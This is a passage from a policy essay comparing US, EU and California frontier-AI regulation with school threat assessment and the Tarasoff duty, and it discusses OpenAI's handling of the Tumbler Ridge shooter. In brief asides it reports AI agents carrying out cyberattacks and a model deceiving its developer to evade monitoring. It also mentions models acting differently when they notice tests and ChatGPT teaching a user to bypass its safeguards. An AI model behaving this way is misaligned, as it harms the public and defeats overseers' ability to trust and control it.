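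Its ability to do so depends partly on staff. When the Code appeared, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter published a statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, asking for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with better pay, faster hiring and a team to follow developments at the frontier. They had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years, which would leave fewer staff for each model.

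The AI Office has since acted on some of the experts' concerns. It has opened the whistleblower channel they had requested, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The experts' model for recruitment was the British institute, which had hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Commission needs testers of that quality, whether in-house or external, because any request for mitigation under Article 93 depends on their evaluation.

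## American state laws and federal proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European duty to assess and mitigate risks. The main rules on frontier models come from California, New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), from a Washington think tank, describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law matters most because so many developers work there. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) counts 32 of the top 50 private AI companies in the state.

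Legislators in California and New York earlier passed bills that set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back, but neither state's law sets one.

### The release bans that two states dropped

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), it would also have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch", and clarified developers' legal liability.

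A score of 40 out of 50 on hacking challenges would not have decided the matter under SB 1047. The developer in the ransom example would have had to judge how much risk remained after applying its filters and access limits. Companies make the same judgement under the Seoul commitments, but under SB 1047 the state could have sued a developer for getting it wrong. The bill did not define "unreasonable", which would have caused arguments, though courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care in negligence cases.

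Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes him calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best approach to protecting the public. Critics had feared it would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI. The fear about open-source AI had some basis, because the developer of an open-weight model would have been responsible for what other people might do with copies it could no longer control.

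New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to a newer Californian law and removed the ban. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) reports that developers must submit transparency reports and safety evaluations before deployment. The act takes effect in January 2027.

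### A law that enforces the developer's own rules

California's newer law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and to follow it. According to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025), the law defines such a risk as at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 injuries or deaths, and the state's attorney general enforces a fine of $1 million per violation.

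SB 53 makes a developer's promise legally binding. Suppose a developer's framework requires a new filter before the release of any model that solves 42 of 50 challenges in an evaluation. If a model solves 45 and the developer releases it without the filter, California can fine the developer. If the framework requires the developer only to "consider" a filter, the state has a much weaker case.

This gives companies a legal reason to promise less. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model, for example, is in its voluntary policy but not in the framework it wrote for legal compliance. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. There is no sign that the law caused the change, but the law did not prevent it.

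SB 53 still has some value as a mitigation duty because it bars a company from publishing a strict framework and then ignoring it. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that it put competitors on equal terms by making disclosure compulsory, and that it formalized what many companies were already doing. Relying on companies' existing practices is also the law's main limitation, because a developer with poor safety practices can publish a framework that describes them accurately.

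Reports to the state mostly concern harm that has already happened. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. As CalMatters points out, the law defines these incidents narrowly. Most kinds count only if they involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The exception is when a model, outside an evaluation, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A test showing that a model could break into a hospital does not count. Even the attacks that AI agents carried out in the summer of 2026 may not have met the definition, and campaigners want the state to broaden it.

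Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of a worrying result that the public does not. SB 53 gives those officials no power to order a fix.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. These can help establish whether a company has kept its promises, which outsiders otherwise struggle to judge, but they can't make weak promises stronger.

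A state can also sue after harm has happened. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. The risk of paying damages gives every developer a reason to act on its findings early, although attacks that are small or hard to trace may never reach a court.

### Verifiers who can only recommend

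In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state framework for independent verification organisations that assess the safety of AI models. He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors, who check whether a model complies with state law. Verifiers have a broader role. A California Assembly committee, analysing an earlier version of SB 813, called them "super-auditors" who can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance.

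According to the State of California, verifiers under SB 813 will review models for safety risks and "make recommendations to address identified risks". Developers can decline these recommendations, and SB 813 doesn't require verification. Governor Newsom's order of 18 September asked state agencies how to make it compulsory.

The timetable was also slow. The June version of the California bill gave the responsible agency until 1 January 2028 to take the main steps towards choosing and regulating verifiers. Newsom has since told state agencies to speed up the work.

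### California's plan for emergency shutdowns

The same September order revived the kill switch from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. He had changed his mind after the summer's attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Newsom's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out the report's main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards for developers instead of leaving each company to write its own. Independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and send regulators their unredacted findings.

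Under California's proposal, officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

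Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the system. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, developers would have to work out tested procedures with their cloud providers in advance for stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. The newspaper acknowledges that it is hard to disable a model already running on independent servers, as copies of an open-weight model would be.

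The report also proposes a standby power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI once that use creates a material risk of catastrophe, but does not recommend an immediate cap. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, wants one now, arguing that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. This objection applies to any rule that waits for strong evidence of an emergency, including the shutdown power.

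None of this was law by early December. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. On 1 December he promised to issue an executive order the following week that would let agencies begin preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws — before they pass* (2026). He said four legislators, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

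An executive order can prepare agencies, but only the legislature can create the shutdown power. The new legislature would be sworn in on 7 December, so the next governor, Xavier Becerra, would be more likely to call any special session. He has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law".

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government had already shown that it could stop a model without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had released both models that same month.

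The suspension was a stronger consequence than any state law provides for, but no rule linked it to an evaluation. Export controls contain no equivalent of a Critical threshold or a European risk tier, so developers could not know in advance which test results would lead to a suspension, or whether similar models would be treated the same way. Because the decision was discretionary, the government could also choose not to suspend a more dangerous model.

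The White House later took a much softer approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and its duties increase with the size of the company.

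Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. A "very large" developer would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

The verifier assesses whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological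 or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

To illustrate how the test might work, suppose a model will bring $10 billion in benefits over a year and has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion (0.01 × $100 billion), so the benefits outweigh the risk. A better filter would cost $20 million and cut the chance of an attack to 0.1%, reducing the expected loss to $100 million.

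Any sensible developer would install the filter, which prevents $900 million of expected losses for $20 million. But on a plain reading of the definition, the model passes without it, because its $10 billion of benefits exceeds its $1 billion of expected losses. The test compares total benefits with total risk and doesn't measure whether another safeguard would be worth its cost. It therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. The people who benefit from the model may also not be the ones harmed in an attack.

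If the chance of an attack is 10% instead of 1%, the expected loss equals the benefits and the model no longer passes. Few people would claim to know that probability to within a factor of ten. The bill leaves the method to the verifiers, who must submit their proposed metrics to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security when they apply for a licence.

There is still a good argument for a test that weighs benefits against risks, because a rule based only on danger could keep a model from hospitals and security teams that would benefit greatly from it. Anthropic also weighs the two in its Risk Reports, but the bill would have an outside verifier make that judgement instead of the company.

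### From a verifier's report to an emergency order

A verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The report must identify any failure to achieve acceptable mitigation and recommend corrective actions. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The developer must send the government a follow-up report, including the opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original findings. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy.

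If new information undermines an earlier report, the verifier must submit a supplement within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether a company has carried out a recommendation.

No clause in the bill expressly requires a developer to follow recommendations. A developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it refuses access, fails to respond or misrepresents its plans in its follow-up report, but the penalties section doesn't mention ignoring a recommendation. The drafters plainly expected some companies to do that. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, but it has a defence if it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them.

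A duty to correct might still arise in two ways. First, a developer must follow its own framework, so it would break the law if it failed to make a correction it had promised there, much as under SB 53. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which could make them stricter than the voluntary ones. Second, the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The phrase appears in a passage about licensing verifiers, and it is unclear whether it would let the government impose corrections on a developer.

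A verifier that finds a failure posing an imminent catastrophic risk, however, must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but isn't required to act.

| Step | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with facts and reasons |
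| Warning | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | A provisional order must already be in force |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Challenge | An expedited hearing within the Commerce Department | Federal court in Washington, D.C. |

An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can be narrow. For instance, it might allow sales only to vetted security firms, or allow use only with particular safeguards. It must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

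The order normally also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a company could slightly modify the model and release it under another name.

Under the bill, these would be the only lawful ways for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not use export controls for that purpose. A suspension like the one in June 2026 might still be lawful if the government gave a different reason, such as stopping a foreign buyer. If the government cited an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to follow the bill's procedure, and the developer would know what it had to fix.

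### When is a catastrophe imminent?

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but called for one priority improvement, which is to give the government more tools for pushing companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". As a supporter that has promoted independent verification for years and accepts no money from AI companies, Fathom has little obvious reason to exaggerate the bill's weakness.

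The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves unclear how close the disaster must be. A catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so the Secretary could argue that one is "present" whenever a dangerous model is on sale with weak safeguards. A company would reply that "imminent" must mean that the disaster is close. Courts would probably give the word some of its ordinary meaning, but the dispute could last for much of a 45-day order.

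The stricter reading would work badly for AI. An engineer can watch a crack in a dam grow, but a released model may look no more dangerous the day before an attack than it did three months earlier. The evaluation could be the last visible warning, so officials who have to wait for evidence of an actual plot will often act too late.

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's order for a suspension. That better protects developers against a mistaken or politically motivated suspension, a reasonable worry for a company whose models the government had suspended in June. It also serves Anthropic's interests, because the company would be one of the few likely to face such an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order wouldn't need a judge's approval first, and courts generally couldn't review it until it became final. Under California's plan, which falls between the two, an order would take effect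 immediately but the developer could go straight to court.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part. Fines would start at $1 million a day. Mandatory participation would solve the access problem that has troubled the British institute. But the bill sets no score that a model must achieve, so a developer could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release its model unless Congress adopted further rules.

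### Who pays the verifiers

A rule based on a verifier's findings depends on the verifier's willingness to report bad news. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them, CalMatters reports. METR is among the best-known organisations in the field, and a newer firm with one large client would feel this pressure more.

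Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and hire their own verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The bill prohibits developers from tying an annual auditor's payment to the auditor's conclusions. It has no explicit rule like this for verifiers, who have the more important job, though the regulations could add one.

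Even with a flat fee, a verifier could feel pressure to write a favourable report without the company asking for one. The company could hire a different verifier the next year, and because only a handful of companies would meet the definition of a very large developer, losing one client could ruin a verifier.

The bill counters this with the threat of losing a licence. A verifier that approves an unsafe model risks its whole business, while one that identifies the problem and recommends an adequate fix is protected. The threat works only if somebody discovers the mistake, which may take years. The bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because few firms could insure themselves against a $100 billion attack, but the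 immunity removes one of the usual reasons for being careful.

As a more direct remedy, California's November report suggests that state officials consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that a developer could not reward a lenient verifier with repeat business. The industry could still pay for verification, and the report proposes a surcharge on verifiers' fees to fund public computing. Officials might choose badly, and a new verifier would need time to learn how a company's systems work, but these drawbacks seem worth accepting when the verifier's report may be the only outside check before a release.

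The FRONTIER Act could prevent California from trying this. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state law the bill targets. Shutdown powers are not on the list, so California could argue that it may still stop a dangerous model, but doing so would be harder without its own inspectors and reports.

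### A serious gap that is not yet an emergency

Suppose the developer in the ransom example is now a very large company and plans to release its new model in three weeks. A verifier gets past the cyber filter in two hours. It concludes that a competent gang could use the model to disable several hospitals, with losses above $1 billion. It also concludes that the gang would need months to prepare and that there is no sign of a plot. The verifier recommends a stronger filter and vetting for users of the most capable version. The developer prefers to release on time and improve the filter later.

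| Text | Must the developer close the gap before release? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Yes, if the remaining risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| SB 53, in force | Only if its own framework requires it |
| SB 813, signed | No; the verifier makes a recommendation |
| California's November plan | Possibly, depending on the standards the state adopts; a shutdown order would need an imminent threat or a serious risk of losing control |
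| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Not expressly; it must respond to the verifier, and its framework or later regulations may require more |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, proposed | No; it must take part in federal testing |
| White House accord | No legal duty |

New York's legislature first passed a version of RAISE that would have worked like SB 1047, but the final law, like SB 53, is about frameworks and disclosure. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could force a company to wait.

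The FRONTIER Act requires the most steps. The Under Secretary receives the verifier's report on the first day. By day 14, the developer replies that it will strengthen the filter in the autumn, and by day 21 the verifier gives its opinion that this is inadequate. The developer can still release the model that day, nine days before its follow-up report to the government is due. The gang can then start work, even though everyone concerned knows about the gap and the public can read a redacted account of it.

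The developer might even dispute that it had failed the test. It could argue that its mitigation was already acceptable, despite the two-hour bypass, if it could show that the model's expected benefits exceeded the expected losses from attacks on hospitals.

Fathom's criticism applies most clearly to this case, and the remedy would require few new procedures. The bill already provides for a finding, a recommended correction, a plan from the developer and an expert opinion on that plan. When the opinion is negative, Congress could allow the Under Secretary to set a deadline for the correction and delay the release until the verifier is satisfied. The developer would have a right of appeal, and the emergency power would remain for cases that cannot wait even a few days.

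## Threat assessment of people

The FRONTIER Act leaves a gap between a serious warning and an emergency. People who try to prevent shootings routinely work in a similar gap, because someone who frightens classmates or colleagues may not have committed a crime. They use behavioural threat assessment, in which trained staff look into a person's threatening behaviour, judge whether it could lead to violence, and act to make violence less likely.

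The US Secret Service developed threat assessment to protect public officials, and schools adapted it after a series of shootings in the 1990s. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2020) reports that about half of American secondary schools had threat assessment teams in 2017–18 and that a growing number of states required them.

### Identify, assess, manage

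The Secret Service's guide for schools, *Enhancing School Safety Using a Threat Assessment Model* (Alathari, Drysdale and colleagues, 2018), advises them to set up a team of teachers, counsellors, administrators and, ideally, a police officer. Students and staff report their concerns to the team, anonymously if they prefer. Other students often know something useful. In 81% of the school attacks the Secret Service had studied earlier, somebody else knew what the attacker was thinking or planning.

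The guide sets a low threshold for offering help and a higher one for calling the police. A sudden drop in grades or withdrawal from friends may justify counselling, but the team should report weapons, physical violence or threats of violence to the police immediately.

The team then investigates 13 themes, including the student's motives, recent setbacks, access to weapons, signs of planning and supportive relationships. Only one of the themes is the student's capacity to carry out an attack. The team isn't expected to predict with certainty whether violence will happen, and it can act before it has finished investigating.

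In the last stage, management, the team draws up a plan for the individual student. It might ask the family to lock away guns, improve security for a likely target, or deal with whatever is making the student desperate. Alathari and colleagues describe a suspended student who had posted a worrying video. He was missing his required tutoring because he had to drive his terminally ill father to medical appointments. The school saw no immediate danger, so it arranged transport for the father, counselling for the son, and a plan for his return to school.

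The plan stays in place until the team is no longer concerned. Alathari and colleagues caution that expelling a student doesn't remove the risk, since several attackers were former students, and expulsion makes it harder for the school to notice if things get worse.

### The decision steps in the school guidelines

Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia turned this general method into a five-step decision tree, now called the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines.

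In step 1, the team interviews the student, the intended victim and any witnesses, and writes down exactly what the student said or did. In step 2, it tries to resolve the threat as "transient", meaning that the student doesn't really intend to hurt anyone. A student who shouted "I'm gonna kill you" during a game and apologises convincingly has made a transient threat. Any threat that the team can't resolve this way is "substantive", and steps 3 and 4 set out the response.

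| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| No threat | None required, though the student's anger may need attention |
| Transient threat | No protective action; counselling or other services if useful |
| Serious substantive threat (to hit or fight someone) | Protect and warn the intended victim, contact parents, try to resolve the conflict, and discipline the student where appropriate |
| Very serious substantive threat (to kill, rape, or badly injure someone with a weapon) | All of the above, plus mental health screening, a police investigation and a safety plan; possibly a short suspension while the team prepares it |

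In step 5, the team has a continuing obligation to carry out the safety plan, stay in contact with the student, check whether the plan is working and revise it if necessary. Anthropic, by contrast, had not said in advance what would have to change before it widened access to its Mythos models.

As a precaution, the guidelines also require the team to treat a threat as substantive if it is unsure whether the threat is transient. Anthropic applied the same kind of rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The rule is workable in schools because most cases end early and the first protective measures are a fairly small burden. According to *Forms for the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines*, about 80% of cases in large samples are transient or not threats, 15% are serious and 5% are very serious.

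The classification is far from perfect, but it is useful. In a study of 844 cases from 339 schools, which Cornell summarises, raters agreed on whether a threat was transient or substantive 70% of the time. The kappa score, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. Students attempted to carry out only 2.5% of all threats, but they were 36 times more likely to attempt substantive threats than transient ones. The real difference may have been larger, because schools were taking precautions against the substantive threats.

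### What the randomised trial found

Cornell, Allen and Fan published a randomised trial of the guidelines in 2012. Cornell and Lovegrove (2012) describe its design in *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*. A school district with 40 schools and about 32,000 students agreed to take part. Half the schools, chosen at random, received training, and the other half waited a year as a control group. The control schools followed a zero-tolerance approach, which typically means removing a student who makes a threat.

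Over one school year, the schools identified 201 students who had made threats, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the others.

| What happened to the student | Trained schools | Control schools | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 56% | 25% | 3.98 |
| Parent conference | 75% | 55% | 2.57 |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% | 0.35 |
| Move to an alternative school | 4% | 20% | 0.13 |

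The odds ratios are adjusted for the student's sex, race and school level and for the severity of the threat. They can make the effects look bigger than they are. For suspension, the odds were 25 to 75 in the trained schools and 49 to 51 in the others, which gives a ratio of about 0.35 even before adjustment. Cornell describes students in the trained schools as about one-third as likely to receive a long suspension, but the percentage suspended was about half that in the other schools.

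Halving suspensions is still a large effect, and schools that followed the guidelines more closely suspended fewer students. The trial is good evidence that a written procedure changes what an institution does after it identifies a threat. It also shows that a duty to respond doesn't have to lead to the harshest response, since the trained schools did more for these students while excluding fewer of them.

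The trial can't show whether the guidelines prevent violence. Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, too few for the researchers to compare the two groups. A much larger trial might show whether the guidelines prevent fights, but school shootings are so rare that even a national trial would probably have too few to compare. Evaluators of frontier models have the same difficulty measuring whether mitigations prevent catastrophes, which are also rare.

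Cornell also has a stake in the results. He discloses in *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) that he is the guidelines' main developer. Random assignment limits how far this could have biased the trial, but a replication by researchers with no connection to the programme would be reassuring.

### The assessment before the Parkland shooting

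On 14 February 2018 a former student, Nikolas Cruz, killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. School officials had carried out a threat assessment of him 17 months earlier.

Florida set up a public safety commission to investigate. According to iNFOnews' *The Latest*, its chairman, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri, told members that Cruz's behaviour and a note in which he wrote "kill" prompted the assessment in September 2016. Government Technology reports that the commission found that an assistant principal had mishandled the assessment, had never done one before and was "not competent" to do so. Gov1's *Broward County Schools Cited for Threat Assessment Failures* adds that the school's administrators did not know how to conduct threat assessments.

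The school therefore had a procedure and used it, but an assessment protects people only if a competent person does it and someone is responsible for acting on the result and checking on the student later. Cruz was no longer at the school when he attacked it. Alathari and colleagues warn about this situation in their guide, published five months after the shooting.

The assessment was one of several missed opportunities. Education Week's *School Climate & Safety News in Brief* (2018) reports that as many as 30 people knew about disturbing behaviour or statements that nobody reported until after the shooting. Some students said they had told administrators about a threat to shoot up the school, but the assistant principal they named denied hearing it.

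In its *Initial Report* (2019), the Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Commission complained that schools lacked accountability for safety. It found that some had still not complied with safety measures that Florida required after the attack. A better assessment in 2016 might not have stopped Cruz, who had more than a year to change his plans or make new ones. But the case shows why a duty to mitigate has to name the person who must act and require someone else to check that they did.

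### A therapist's duty to protect

Most threat assessment rests on professional guidance and school policy. California's courts imposed a legal duty on therapists after a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October 1969 the student killed her.

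Her parents sued. In 1974 the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists had a duty to warn. It reheard the case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, and in 1976 replaced that duty with a broader one to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A therapist might meet it by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps the situation required. The psychologist had already reported the danger, so a duty only to tell the authorities would have changed little.

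The duty applies when a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession. Without the second condition, a therapist could avoid the duty by not asking whether a patient is dangerous.

Other states followed with their own laws, some requiring therapists to act and others only permitting them to break confidentiality. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards used these differences, and differences in when the laws took effect, to estimate how the laws affected homicide. He concluded that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by about 5%.

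Edwards's explanation was that the laws weaken confidentiality. A patient who knows that a therapist may have to report violent thoughts might keep quiet about them or avoid treatment, and so miss the help that would have prevented a killing. If this is right, a duty meant to protect victims can reduce the information needed to protect them. Requiring AI companies to act on their own test results raises the same concern.

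But there are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Edwards's method controls for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country, but it can't fully separate the effect of a new law from the effects of other changes in the same state at about the same time. Homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that had little to do with therapy. State totals also don't show whether the additional killers had avoided treatment or hidden anything from a therapist.

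The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In a state with 1,000 homicides a year, a 5% increase would mean 50 more killings. Confidential therapy must then have been preventing at least 50 killings a year before the law changed, although most killers were probably unlikely to see a therapist. The mechanism is plausible and it would be unwise to ignore it, but the 5% figure is too uncertain to decide whether such duties do more harm than good.

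### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then committed suicide. The victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, five schoolchildren and an education assistant. OpenAI has confirmed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

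An automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations describing gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company decided the account had not met this threshold.

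OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about referring users to the police. It pointed out that an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder, and that referrals raise privacy concerns. It also had mainly the conversations to go on, whereas a school team can interview a student and ask friends what is going on, and many people write about violence without planning any.

But OpenAI required a threat to be imminent before it would tell anyone. The Secret Service advises schools to report threats of violence immediately and expects a team to keep managing a worrying case that is not yet urgent. OpenAI had a strong response for emergencies, but in less urgent cases it only banned the user. The ban protected its service from misuse but did not protect the people of Tumbler Ridge.

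The ban didn't even keep the shooter off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police released the shooter's name. Vennavally-Rao's (2026) *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* reports that in September an American journalist who had revealed some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

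Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems. They had removed guns from the home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny of other online activity*. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look into the shooter again, or it might only have added to the information they already had.

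After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would strengthen its rules for contacting the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement, and get better at detecting banned users who return. According to TVN24's Polish news report *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*, chief executive Sam Altman published an apology in a local newspaper on 24 April. OpenAI later restricted practical information about weapons for teenage users, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

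OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company gave no earlier figure, so readers can't tell how much its practice has changed. The total doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months.

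British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in California in September. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting' school shooter* reports their central allegation that OpenAI's reviewers had found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but its leaders declined to make one. If that is true, nothing obliged the company to follow its own reviewers' assessment. The complaint also notes that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, but left the choice to the company.

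The plaintiffs want the court to recognise a duty to warn, much as Tarasoff's parents did. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company, and all the claims are untested (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI could argue that it is nothing like a therapist, who has professional training and a relationship with one patient. The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI chose to monitor its users for violence and had already identified this user.

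A broad duty would also have drawbacks. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted in The Straits Times, warned that it would be a mistake to let AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People who fear a police visit may also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, as Edwards believed patients stopped telling therapists. However, a chatbot that encourages those thoughts is a poor substitute for treatment.

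### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Unlike OpenAI's finding about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, a dangerous-capability evaluation concerns a model rather than a person. Millions of people are physically able to attack a school, so a threat assessment team learns very little from capacity alone and looks for signs of intent. A model that solves 40 of 50 hacking challenges likewise has a capability but no intention to steal. But once a company has released the model, many people can use it, and some of them will already intend harm. A developer that waited for signs of intent, as a school does, would usually need evidence about strangers.

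Tests of what a model does without being asked are closer to threat assessment. The British institute's simulated supply-chain attacks are one example, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The comparison is still loose, because a school can learn about a student's motives from friends and family, while testers may not be able to tell whether a model is behaving well because it has noticed the test.

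A model can also be copied, while a safety plan covers a single, known student. Nobody can track every copy of an open-weight model, so nearly all the mitigation has to come before release. A hosted model is easier to manage than a person in this respect, because the developer can monitor every session and withdraw the model from all users at once.

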